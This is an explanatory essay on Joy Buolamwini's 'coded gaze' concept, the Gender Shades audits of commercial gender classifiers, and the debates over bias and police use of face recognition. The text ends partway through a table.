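# The "coded gaze": Joy Buolamwini's account of how AI systems carry the bias of those who build them

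## The white mask and what "coded gaze" means

The "coded gaze" is a term for the way a technology reflects the priorities, preferences and prejudices of the people who shape it. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, coined it in 2016 as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and has used it in two theses and a book, *Unmasking AI* (2023). The term is part of a wider literature on algorithmic bias, the tendency of some automated systems to treat certain groups worse than others. Buolamwini came to the subject through an art project that did not work on her.

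Buolamwini describes the project in a 2019 exhibition essay that Google Arts & Culture republished. In 2015, for a class on turning science fiction into real objects, she laid half-silvered glass over a screen so that viewers would see something like a lion or a quotation on top of their own reflection. She called it the Aspire Mirror. It used a webcam and ready-made software to follow the viewer's face, but the software kept losing hers. One night she came back from a party with a white Halloween mask, put it on, and the mirror worked. When she took it off, the software lost her again. It found her lighter-skinned colleagues' faces almost at once. For the class demonstration, she used a volunteer with lighter skin to be safe.

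This had happened to her before. As an undergraduate at Georgia Tech, she had used her white roommate's face to finish a robotics assignment, the Los Angeles Times recounts in *She set out to build robots. She ended up exposing big tech* (2023). Later, on a tour in Hong Kong, another robot also failed to detect her. She asked about the software and learned that both robots used the same code libraries.

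### What the mirror had to do

The mirror needed only face detection, finding a face in an image. Gender classification labels a face male or female. Face recognition matches a face to an identity, either to confirm one person (a phone that unlocks for its owner) or to search a gallery of many (a police database). In *Gender Shades* (2017), her master's thesis, Buolamwini calls detection the fundamental task because the others depend on it. A classifier never receives a face that the detector has missed, so a weakness in detection can go unnoticed in the results of later tasks.

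Developers train a face detector on images with boxes drawn around the faces, and an algorithm uses this training data to find the patterns that separate face from background. In 2001, Paul Viola and Michael Jones published the design that made real-time detection practical. It compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in the image and uses quick early tests to discard regions unlikely to hold a face. Developers then score a system on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled examples that lets them compare systems.

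In a 2016 TEDx talk, Buolamwini attributed the mirror's failure to training data, explaining that if the training faces are not diverse, a face far from their norm is harder to detect. That is plausible, but the failure alone doesn't establish it. She was using a webcam she called cheap. A white mask is also bright, with strong contrast around the eyes, and a detector that compares light and dark patches will respond to contrast. The program worked for her colleagues, so it wasn't simply broken, but this doesn't separate the effect of the training data from that of the camera or the lighting in the room.

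### One term, several meanings

Buolamwini dates the term to an article she published on Medium in May 2016, which called for a movement for inclusive code. The movement became the Algorithmic Justice League, which she says in Time she founded the same year. She writes in her thesis that the push came from hearing Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, speak at a bookshop. The League set out to publicise failures of AI, build tools for finding them, and supply better benchmarks and practices. It campaigns for "the excoded", whom its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* defines as "those negatively impacted by AI".

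In her thesis, Buolamwini defines the coded gaze in two different ways in consecutive sentences. She first defines it as bias in AI that can lead to exclusion or discrimination, which is a fault that a given system, such as a webcam, may or may not have. She then defines it as the view, which a person rather than a system would hold, that any technology humans create will reflect individual or collective values and priorities and, if nobody checks, prejudices.

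Buolamwini's later definitions continued to vary. In a 2018 op-ed, *When the Robot Doesn't See Dark Skin*, she used the term for the process by which designers' priorities and prejudices, "conscious and unconscious", shape AI systems, which makes the gaze a cause. In an essay for Time, *Artificial intelligence has a problem with gender and racial bias*, she again used it for the bias itself, an outcome. In the 2019 exhibition essay, she added power to the definition, writing that the gaze reflects the preferences, priorities "and at times prejudices" of those able to shape technology. The book's definition is nearly the same but omits "at times". Nguyen's review, *Unmasking AI*, quotes it as "priorities, preferences, and prejudices of those who have the power to shape technology". In her doctoral thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits* (2022), Buolamwini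 applied the term to the ways in which "discrimination and other harms" become embedded in algorithmic systems.

The words "other harms" broaden the idea well beyond the mirror example. Buolamwini told the Los Angeles Times that accurate systems can also be abused, and gave the example of a drone with a gun, a camera and facial recognition. Such a weapon might be equally accurate for every group, so it would not be an example of the coded gaze in the 2016 sense.

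The term's looseness is a problem because evidence for one meaning isn't automatically evidence for another. A measured gap in error rates shows an outcome, but it doesn't show whose priorities produced the gap or whether those people had the power to act differently.

Still, the change to the version about power was an improvement, as the Aspire Mirror shows. Buolamwini coded the mirror herself, and it failed to detect her. She reused the code for UpBeat Walls, a project that let people paint a wall with their smiles, and darker-skinned users also had trouble using it. The introduction to her 2017 thesis opens with the motto "Whoever codes the system, embeds her views," but the bias she embedded came with the software library she used. *The Coded Gaze* (2021), the privacy group EPIC's account of a 2020 talk, described the gaze as belonging to "those who create code". By that wording, Buolamwini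 would be responsible for her own exclusion. The version about power places the responsibility with whoever built and tested the library before it reached Atlanta and Hong Kong.

### Why a "gaze"

Buolamwini told the journalist Tonya Mosley, in *If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation*, that the "coded gaze" is a "cousin concept" of the male gaze and the white gaze. The idea of the male gaze comes from the film theorist Laura Mulvey's 1975 essay "Visual Pleasure and Narrative Cinema", which argued that classical Hollywood films make the spectator see from a man's point of view. The camera, the hero and the audience all look at the woman, whose role is to be looked at. Mulvey's argument is about how films are constructed, so it does not depend on any director's ill will, and women in the audience are given the same point of view as men.

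The white gaze applies this idea to race, treating whiteness as the unmarked position from which everyone else looks different. One of its main sources is *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952) by the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon, who described how white strangers stared at him and saw a Black body before anything else. Buolamwini, whose own mask was a Halloween costume, made the connection herself in an essay that The Good Men Project reposted. She wrote that the mirror had reminded her of Fanon's book and its theme of putting on a metaphorical mask to fit a dominant culture's norms.

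The phrase "algorithmic bias" suggests a fault that a technician could fix without asking who built the system. The analogy with a gaze is useful mainly because a gaze has a standpoint, which raises the question of whose it is. The analogy is imperfect, since Mulvey's women are on display, whereas the mirror could not detect Buolamwini's face. Both conditions occur together in policing. In her thesis, Buolamwini cites an investigation of US police departments which found that African Americans were more likely than others to face facial recognition searches, though the benchmarks for such systems contained few faces like theirs.

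The larger difficulty is that a film has a director and a camera position, while a face detector is built by many people who may never have met. For the metaphor to mean anything, one has to show where their choices affect the detector.

### How bias gets in without anyone wanting it

The first of these choices is whose faces to collect. *Unmasking the bias in facial recognition algorithms*, MIT Sloan's excerpt from the book, describes the making of IJB-A, a US government benchmark whose creators wanted wide geographic diversity. They chose public figures to avoid privacy problems. Most public figures are men, who held 76.7% of seats in the world's parliaments at the time. Colonial history and colourism (the preference for lighter skin within a racial group) also favour lighter-skinned people in public life, and requiring a minimum number of images or clips per person favours people the media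 already cover. Buolamwini calls these inherited skews "power shadows". About 80% of the people in the finished set had lighter skin, and 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

Software can make the skew worse. MegaFace, a set of a million images, was compiled by using an existing detector to pick faces out of a huge photo collection. If such a detector tends to miss a certain kind of face, those faces are left out of the new dataset, and systems trained on it inherit the gap.

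The camera also affects the data. If a manufacturer has tuned automatic exposure on pale skin, a dark face in poor light comes out as a patch with little detail, and relabelling the image can't restore the detail. In her thesis, Buolamwini discusses both sensor readings and skewed data collection as influences on training data.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as success. In the years when Buolamwini was struggling with her mirror, Facebook published papers that put its face verification at over 97% accuracy. A figure like that describes performance on one benchmark, and a single overall score can hide a system's failure on a whole group. Darker-skinned women make up 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, so a system that failed on all of them and on nobody else would score 95.6% if each person counted once. Splitting the results by gender alone, or by skin type alone, would still partly hide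 the failure, because these women would be grouped with people for whom the system works. This is why Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, named "single-axis" evaluation to a committee of the US House of Representatives as a source of harm in its own right. A team whose system works on all its members' faces has little reason to ask for results by both gender and skin type. Buolamwini also told the committee that most people in the field are shielded from the damage AI can do, and so tend to undervalue the problem.

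The last decision is whether to release the system. Amazon built a model to screen job applicants and trained it on past hiring, but the model gave lower scores to résumés that mentioned women's colleges. The engineers could not remove the bias, and the company did not adopt the tool. Buolamwini cites this as proof that companies can stop, so going ahead is also a choice.

No one in this sequence needs to dislike dark-skinned people. As Buolamwini writes in the thesis, "Intent is not essential for a system to discriminate"; unequal effects on different social groups are enough. This follows from her definition of discrimination as disparate impact, the US legal doctrine under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because of whom it burdens. A critic could accept every figure above and still object to the word "prejudices", which ordinarily refers to attitudes. "Priorities" fits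 the evidence better, because the pale faces in IJB-A resulted from its creators putting privacy and convenience first, not from a preference for such faces.

### Data or makers?

The main conceptual objection is that this kind of bias comes from data and that who built the system is irrelevant. People debated this publicly in June 2020, after PULSE, a Duke University model that generates a sharp face to match a blurred one, turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. As Synced (2020) reported, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, tweeted that machine learning systems are biased when their data is biased, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team and had worked with Buolamwini on her research, replied that she was sick of this framing.

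According to a detailed account in The Gradient of what followed, Gebru objected that harms can't be reduced to dataset bias. LeCun replied that he had not done so, and listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective it optimises and how people deploy it. He argued that older systems relied on hand-designed features, which could introduce bias, but that modern networks learn their features from raw inputs, leaving data as the primary source of bias.

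The evidence from PULSE is mixed. Its developers also blamed imbalanced training data, and *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that when they trained the system on a more diverse dataset, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%. But a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database describes an experiment in which the artist Mario Klingemann kept the same face generator and training data. He started the search from different random points and got a more varied set of faces from the same pixelated image of Obama.

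Another researcher in the thread, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, pointed to the objective function, and a small example shows how it can matter. Suppose ten people could equally well lie behind one blurred image, seven with light skin (brightness 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and three with dark skin (0.3). The guess that minimises average squared error is the mean, 0.65. Minimising average absolute error instead gives the median, 0.8, which does not reflect the three dark faces at all. El Mhamdi had expected absolute error to be the fairer of the two, and in this example it is not, but the maker's choice of objective still changes who appears in the result, even when the data stay the same.

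A simpler reply is that somebody chose the data. Buolamwini had made the point in her TEDx talk four years earlier: "Training sets don't just materialize out of nowhere." When LeCun proposed balancing the categories during training, Alex Rubinsteyn answered that this too is an algorithmic choice, and the computer scientist Charles Isbell complained that LeCun's framing takes responsibility away from the designer. The critics have the stronger argument about responsibility, but LeCun has some reason to concede less than they wanted about the mechanism, because an engineer whose detector misses dark faces should probably look at the training set first. The same failure can involve both skewed data and makers who did not check it.

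### What would count against the idea

That reply risks making the theory fit every possible failure if collecting, failing to collect, measuring and failing to measure all count as makers' decisions. The second definition in the 2017 thesis has the same problem. Under that definition, a detector that works on everybody reflects inclusive values and one that fails on some people reflects exclusive values, so no result could count against it. The definition may still be useful as advice about where to look.

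The narrower claims could be proved wrong. If errors fell evenly across groups, or fell hardest on the people best represented in datasets and development teams, the coded gaze would be a poor description of face analysis. If a gap persisted after developers had balanced the training data, changed the benchmark and reported results by group, the physics of cameras or something in the task itself would explain it better than anyone's priorities. A defender could reply that somebody chose the camera, but that reply relies on the unfalsifiable version of the claim. If companies with very different workforces and home markets produced the same gap, the makers' identity would matter less than the tools and datasets they share, as the case of the robot in Hong Kong already suggests. The most favourable result for Buolamwini would be a gap that shrank soon after an outsider published it, since that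 would suggest the makers had been able to fix it but had not made it a priority.

Buolamwini told the Los Angeles Times that, as a scientist, she could not call the technology biased from her own experience alone and wanted a rigorous evaluation. For her master's thesis, she turned from face detection to gender classification and began by building her own benchmark.

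## The Gender Shades audit

After her TED talk went online, Buolamwini ran her profile picture through four demonstrations of face analysis software. Two failed to find a face and two got her gender wrong, according to her account on the project's website. To find out whether her own features were the reason, she tested such software on a larger group of people. In February 2018, she and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, published the results in a paper titled "Gender Shades", which was also the main title of her thesis. The paper describes an algorithmic audit, a test of a system from outside that measures how its error rates differ between groups.

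### A benchmark made of parliamentarians

Like IJB-A, the 2014 gender classification benchmark Adience had few darker faces, and 86.2% of the people in it had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They used public figures, as IJB-A had, but chose parliaments that ranked high for their share of women, in countries towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Darker women make up 21.3% of their benchmark, almost five times their share of IJB-A.

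Gender Shades grouped people by skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between countries and each covers many skin colours. It used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The scale is coarse for this purpose, since three of its six types can describe people usually seen as white. Three annotators, including the authors, labelled the faces, and a surgical dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The analysis combined types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker", so an error of one type would rarely change a face's group. The annotators inferred gender from names, titles and photographs, and used only "male" and "female" because the companies' products did.

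*Gender Shades* then reported errors for combinations of gender and skin type, which is called intersectional analysis. Gebru (2019), in *Race and Gender*, uses a lawsuit that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw often cites to explain why. In 1976, Emma DeGraffenreid alleged that General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges rejected the claim because the company hired both Black people and women. But it hired women as secretaries, a job it did not give Black people, and it did not consider women for factory work.

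### Who the classifiers got wrong

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold to software developers. The error rates for darker women were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM, where random guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time. No system's error rate for lighter men exceeded 0.8%.

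IBM's results show how an overall figure can hide this. The group sizes below come from the paper's percentages.

| Group | People | Error rate | Mistakes (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 271 | 34.7% | 94 |
| Darker men | 318 | 12.0% | 38 |
| Lighter women | 296 | 7.1% | 21 |
| Lighter men | 385 | 0.3% | 1 |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 12.1% | 154 |

Darker women are about a fifth of the benchmark but account for 61% of the errors. Their error rate is 34.7%, far higher than the rates found by splitting the results by gender alone (20.3% for women) or by skin type alone (22.4% for darker people). It is also higher than the sum of the separate gaps for gender and skin type would predict. Among lighter people, the rate is 6.8 points higher for women than for men, and among men, it is 11.7 points higher for darker people than for lighter people. Adding both gaps to the 0.3% rate for lighter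 men gives 18.8%, a little over half the actual rate for darker women.

Buolamwini and Gebru appear to have swapped two labels in the paper's results table, though this doesn't affect the figures above or the headline result. They define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value (PPV), which for women is the share of faces labelled female that belong to women. But the arithmetic above works only if the row marked PPV contains the true positive rate (TPR), the share of each group that the system labelled correctly. IBM's system labelled about 452 of the 567 women and about 39 of the 703 men as female. Women were therefore 452 of the 491 people labelled female, or 92.1%. This is the PPV, but the table lists it as the TPR.

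Buolamwini and Gebru had included Face++, a Chinese system, because earlier research found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries tended to do better on their own populations. Its error rate for darker women was almost the same as IBM's. The companies may have relied on similar data, but darker women may also have been rare in both workforces, and the similar error rates fit either explanation. The benchmark included only Africans and Europeans, so it couldn't show whether Face++ did better on East Asian faces.

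### Skin colour, or something that goes with it

The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones, so differences in photography might have caused the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately, where the portraits were consistent and the parliament had 346 darker and 91 lighter members. They found the same pattern. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker women and nobody else. IBM's error rate was 33.1% for darker women and zero for lighter women.

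Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter women, so the zero error rate is weak evidence that the system makes no mistakes on that group. A system with a true error rate of 10% would get all 27 right about 6% of the time. The check also can't rule out the effect of a camera whose exposure suits pale skin, since such a camera would photograph darker members of the same parliament less well. Microsoft's perfect score on darker South African men doesn't rule it out either, because a classifier that tends to answer "male" when a face is unclear would also get those men right.

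*Gender Shades* cautioned that skin colour might not be the whole cause, since darker skin could go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. At IBM Research, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018). The terms of use kept them from working with the original benchmark, so they assembled 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments. IBM's August 2018 classifier misclassified 17.5% of the darker-skinned women and at most 1.5% of any other group.

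They then changed only the brightness of the skin in each picture and ran the classifier again. If dark skin caused the errors, lightening it should have corrected them. A uniform shift in brightness corrected the labels of only 5 of the 212 darker women, and a more realistic method corrected 9. Darkening the 296 lighter women produced no new errors with the uniform shift and two with the realistic method. The researchers concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. That is slightly too strong, because the classifier had mislabelled only 33 darker women by their count, so nine corrections are about a quarter of its errors on them. Most of the errors remained, but brightening a picture can't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

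Hair looked like a better explanation, since 29 of those 33 women had short hair. But when the researchers trained other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude hair, the gap between darker and lighter women remained. They couldn't run that test on IBM's commercial system, where hair may still have mattered. They also trained a network on photographs of celebrities and searched for the smallest part of each portrait that was enough to produce its label. For women, it was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and makeup was a strong cue. The network had apparently learned what women look like from celebrities, who wear more makeup in photographs than most women do.

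This attributes the gap to faces and conventions of femininity rather than skin, but it still points to training data. Muthukumar and colleagues recommended datasets that vary by ethnicity, profession, culture and economic status. Singh, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Anatomizing Bias in Facial Analysis*, survey later work, including an experiment in which imbalanced training data widened the gap in gender classification. In a face recognition study they describe, training on one particular group produced less bias than training on a balanced set, so balancing the data may not remove bias. Other face recognition research has also cast doubt on skin tone as a cause. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) recounts two experiments by Krishnapriya and colleagues, who found no clear evidence that darker skin in itself causes more false matches.

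### What an outsider can learn about priorities

Buolamwini and Gebru could submit pictures and read the labels, but they had no access to the training data, and the companies' documentation did not describe it. They therefore couldn't tell from the error rates whether a company had trained its system on mostly pale faces. Nor could they tell whether its engineers had never checked for a gap in accuracy or had found one and released the product anyway.

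None of the three companies' documentation reported how its classifier performed on existing gender benchmarks, so a developer who bought the service had no published figure to question. This is evidence that accuracy, or at least telling customers about it, was a low priority for the companies. Their response once they knew about the accuracy gap is better evidence of their priorities.

Buolamwini sent the results to all three companies in December 2017. Microsoft replied that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy and was investing in research on bias. IBM replied that it had spent nine months on a new version with different training data and would release that version within weeks. Face++ had not answered by 6 February 2018.

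On 21 August 2018, Buolamwini and the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test on the same portraits and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. All three original companies had released new versions by then. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, reported large improvements for all three:

| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
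|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 8.7% |

The photographs were the same, so their quality can't explain why the 2017 systems did worse. Microsoft's error rate for darker women fell by more than 90%, and its overall accuracy rose, so the company did not have to sacrifice one group to help another. IBM and Microsoft both credited better data. This supports Yann LeCun's view of the mechanism, but also Buolamwini's view of responsibility, because the companies were able to get better data within months.

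Whether the audit caused the improvement is less certain. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) presents Gender Shades as an example of outside scrutiny that led to fairer systems. As evidence that the audit had this effect, Raji and Buolamwini point out that Amazon and Kairos, which it had left out, had error rates in 2018 much like those of the named companies in 2017. Without 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, however, their rate of improvement is unknown. If IBM's account is accurate, the company began its new version months before it heard from Buolamwini. The audit may therefore have sped up work that was already under way.

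A company could also have tuned its product to this particular test. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the benchmark to anyone, but the paper contained enough information to reconstruct it. They also left out faces that a system failed to detect, so a failure like the one Buolamwini experienced with her mirror would not have counted as an error.

### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, who managed artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, responded in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, which defended the company's image analysis service. Wood wrote that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which describes a face, and that this was a poor measure of facial recognition, which uses different technology and training data. He added that they had used a version from before a major update in November 2018 and had not stated their confidence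 threshold. Amazon tested the new version on 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups and found that gender classification was about equally accurate for all the groups.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank, made similar criticisms, mostly of the press, in *Note to Press* (2019). It argued that news stories had gone from discussing gender classification to discussing police searches without evidence that the police had any substantial use for software that guesses gender.

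Wood was right that an error rate for gender labels isn't an error rate for matching identities. Buolamwini replied that any system that analyses faces needs testing for harmful bias, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. She also pointed out that police could use a gender label to narrow a search. A group of researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, took her side. In a letter quoted in Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019), they wrote that bias in one system "is cause for concern in the other". That claim is as strong as it should be, because a gap in gender classification is a good reason to test recognition, but only a test of recognition can measure any gap there.

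The dispute over confidence is about which labels to count. A classifier can return a confidence score with each label, and a customer can ignore any label that scores below a threshold. Amazon recommended a threshold of 99% where a mistake could harm someone. Raji and Buolamwini counted the highest-scoring label, however low its score. They measured an error rate of 16.97% for darker women on IBM's system, while IBM reported 3.46% on its own replica of the benchmark. The rates differed because IBM had counted only labels above 99% confidence. When IBM's researchers counted every label, they got 17.5%.

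A confidence threshold lowers the error rate by leaving some people unlabelled, and it may exclude some groups more than others. In the 2017 audit, IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker women, so a strict threshold would probably have excluded more of them than of any other group. Reporting only the remaining errors would hide those exclusions. Buolamwini replied that a system can also give wrong answers with high confidence scores, and Muthukumar and colleagues found darker women whom IBM's classifier labelled male with scores above 0.9. She added that many users keep the default settings. A sheriff's office that used Rekognition told the website Gizmodo that it set no threshold.

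Buolamwini responded to the point about the outdated version by asking how many customers had moved to the new one. That is a fair question about harm, but it doesn't answer Wood's claim that the new version was better. She also objected that Amazon had not released enough about the dataset in its internal test for anyone to assess it. The test's six ethnic categories were another weakness, because a label such as "African American" covers people with a wide range of skin types, and the service could perform worse on those with the darkest skin without much effect on the group's average. Buolamwini (2019), in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing*, urged the company to submit the models its customers were using to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Wood had said that Amazon would work with the institute, but that its service could not be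 downloaded for testing elsewhere.

Later evidence suggests that Amazon did improve. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested gender classification on a new set of faces and found gaps between groups of only 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, but 19.10 for Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had named. They warned that companies may fix only the task an audit measures, and their results are consistent with that. The results also strengthen the case that naming a company makes a difference.

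### After the scores

The figures from 2017 and 2018 describe products that have since changed or disappeared. IBM no longer makes face analysis software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification in 2023, as the Algorithmic Justice League noted on the project's fifth anniversary. The League has stopped distributing the benchmark because European data protection law now covers many of the portraits. It offers the classifiers' original outputs instead. Researchers can use these to recheck the old scores, but they need new face images to test a current system.

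Microsoft's classifier had almost closed the gap by August 2018, but the company's decision went further. Gebru had argued in 2019 that even accurate gender classification can do harm, because software that sorts everyone into male and female can misgender transgender people or expose them in public. An audit that treats those two labels as the correct answers can't measure that harm. If a company's products reflect its priorities, the decision to sell a gender classifier reflected them before anyone measured its errors.

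## The idea applied to face recognition and image generators

In 2018, the year Gender Shades came out, Buolamwini released "AI, Ain't I a Woman?", a spoken-word poem with a video. The title comes from a speech that Sojourner Truth, who had escaped slavery, gave to a women's rights convention in Ohio in 1851. While Buolamwini reads, the video shows photographs of famous Black women alongside the output of commercial face analysis products. The products had labelled pictures of Oprah Winfrey, Michelle Obama and Serena Williams as male.

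In her doctoral thesis, Buolamwini calls the video an "evocative audit", a work that shows what a system's failures mean to people. She argues that error rates can be evidence of systematic discrimination but don't show how it harms people, and that publishing them doesn't necessarily get anyone to act. An evocative audit has to include a "counter-demo", a public demonstration of the system failing, whereas companies tend to demonstrate a product on faces it handles well. A counter-demo also requires less trust than a table of results. Readers of Gender Shades have to accept a dermatologist's judgement of a parliamentarian's skin type, but viewers of the video already know that Winfrey is a woman.

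The weakness of a counter-demo is that its maker picks the examples. In August 2018, Microsoft's classifier got 1.5% of darker women wrong. At that rate, someone who tries photographs of 100 such women has a 78% chance of finding at least one mistake, and can then show only that one. Even at IBM's 2017 error rate for lighter men, 0.3%, the chance is about 26%. A counter-demo can prove that a failure happens but not how often. Amazon's software labeled Winfrey male with 76.5% confidence, so a customer who followed the company's advice to use a 99% threshold would have ignored the label. Buolamwini presents the two kinds of audit as complementary, and the video is fair largely because Gender Shades had already measured the pattern it illustrates.

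### From wrong labels to the excoded

In her June 2019 testimony to the House science committee, Buolamwini concentrated on uses where failures do more harm than a wrong gender label, which may have little effect on a person. She was concerned about errors that fall mostly on groups who are already badly off, and about what she called "exclusion overhead", the extra time and effort people spend fitting into a system that its designers optimised for somebody else. Uber, for example, made drivers stop and photograph themselves so that software could compare the picture with their profile. One transgender driver reported going through more than 100 such checks in 18 months and then being suspended for inconsistent photos. An error rate would not include the working time drivers lost to checks that accepted their pictures.

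The testimony had a section on "the ExCoded", the people AI systems harm. Robert Williams, a Black man from the Detroit area, is one of the best-documented cases. Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in June 2020 that, after someone stole watches worth $3,800 from a shop, the state police compared a still from the security video with a database of photographs. The software returned Williams's old driving licence picture as a possible match. Detectives put it in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him although she had seen only the video. In January 2020, officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Detroit settled with him in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed to stop making arrests based on a face match alone.

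Nobody can tell from one false match whether skewed training data caused it, since every system makes false matches and the still image was poor. The detectives also made several choices after the software produced a possible match. The case fits Buolamwini's later, broader definition of the coded gaze, which includes "other harms", better than it fits the original claim about bias in software.

### Why three companies stopped selling to the police

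On 8 June 2020, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition, which it extended indefinitely in 2021. On 11 June, Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until there was a national law.

The protests over George Floyd's murder on 25 May explain the timing much better than the audits do. The audit results for Amazon had been public for 17 months, and the company had spent much of that time disputing them. But the protests were about police violence, and the audits help explain why technology companies responded by giving up this product in particular. IBM's letter called for bias testing of AI used by law enforcement, which Buolamwini had been demanding for years.

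The halts also didn't affect most of the market. The system that produced Williams's match used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. Neither audit had named these companies, and both kept selling to police. This suggests that naming companies matters, though the three that stopped were also well known and had far more business outside policing. IBM's withdrawal had limits too. In 2023, The Verge reported that the company had signed a contract with the British government for a biometrics platform that would include face matching.

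The Algorithmic Justice League has since campaigned against face scans at US airports. At many checkpoints, the Transportation Security Administration compares a traveller's face with the photo on their identity document. Travellers may decline, and the League's "Freedom Flyers" campaign encourages them to do so and to report how officers treated them. The League's main objection is about consent, so it would remain even if the cameras worked equally well on everyone. A bipartisan Senate bill would have restricted the scans, but in July 2025 a committee dropped a planned vote on it after the travel industry objected.

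### Should the software get better at all?

Some critics think Buolamwini asked for the wrong thing in her early work. In "Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition" (2017), the programmer Nabil Hassein saw no reason for Black people to help the state recognise and watch them more reliably. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum made a broader version of the argument in a 2018 essay, where they called solving bias a "seductive diversion". They argued that work on fairness can end up perfecting surveillance tools while drawing attention away from whether anyone should build them.

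Later events gave the critics some support. In 2019, the New York Daily News reported that contractors gathering faces for Google had targeted homeless Black people in Atlanta, offering them $5 gift cards. Google wanted more diverse data so that its phones would recognise darker faces. Better accuracy also doesn't change whom the police choose to scan. In 2025, ethnic minority people made up 24% of those whom South Wales officers picked for face checks by smartphone, but about 7% of the local population and 11% of arrests, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The force had scanned only 271 people, so the exact share is uncertain. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, takes the critics' position today. In its article *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack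 Up Real-World Harms*, Guariglia (2025) calls the technology too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is accurate.

Buolamwini replies that accurate systems can be abused too. In May 2019, she asked Congress for a moratorium on police use of face recognition. A month later, she warned the science committee that collecting more data to correct an imbalance raises problems of consent and privacy. Her position concedes most of what Hassein wanted, but it doesn't fully answer Powles and Nissenbaum. A company can treat a published error rate as a target, meet it, and then present its product as fair. Buolamwini can't stop companies from using her benchmark this way, even if she asks for a moratorium on other grounds.

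### Have the gaps closed?

Industry groups make nearly the opposite objection, that the best systems now have little bias left to fix. The evidence on both sides comes mostly from NIST, the US standards institute. It began testing for demographic differences after Gender Shades, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST's December 2019 report covered 189 algorithms. In one-to-one matching, many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which is better evidence that a system's origins matter than Gender Shades could get from Face++.

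The Security Industry Association, a trade group, has pointed to later NIST data in which the top 20 algorithms were between 99.7% and 99.8% accurate for Black and white men and women. Algorithms this accurate can still produce false matches far more often for some groups than for others. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a face comparison vendor, cites a Federation of American Scientists finding that the top-performing system as of March 2025 had a false positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

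A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose the system wrongly matches two different men from the second group once in 10 million comparisons. For the women, the rate would be about once in 28,000, so the system would be right more than 99.99% of the time for either group. But if it searched 10,000 photographs of people from the same group as the person being sought, it would produce a false match in about one in 1,000 searches for the men and three in ten for the women. The ratio of 358 compares two extreme groups, so the typical gap is smaller, and its practical effect depends on the size of the database and the system's settings.

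Those settings are central to the most detailed recent test of a system in police use. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) examined the Cognitec software that British forces use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory reused a 2022 Metropolitan Police dataset with photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody pictures, with roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. The software gives each possible match a similarity score, and the police see only those above a threshold. The table shows how often the software found people who were in the database and how often it returned somebody else for people who were not.

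| Threshold | Correct person found | False match: Black women | Black men | Asian women | Asian men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
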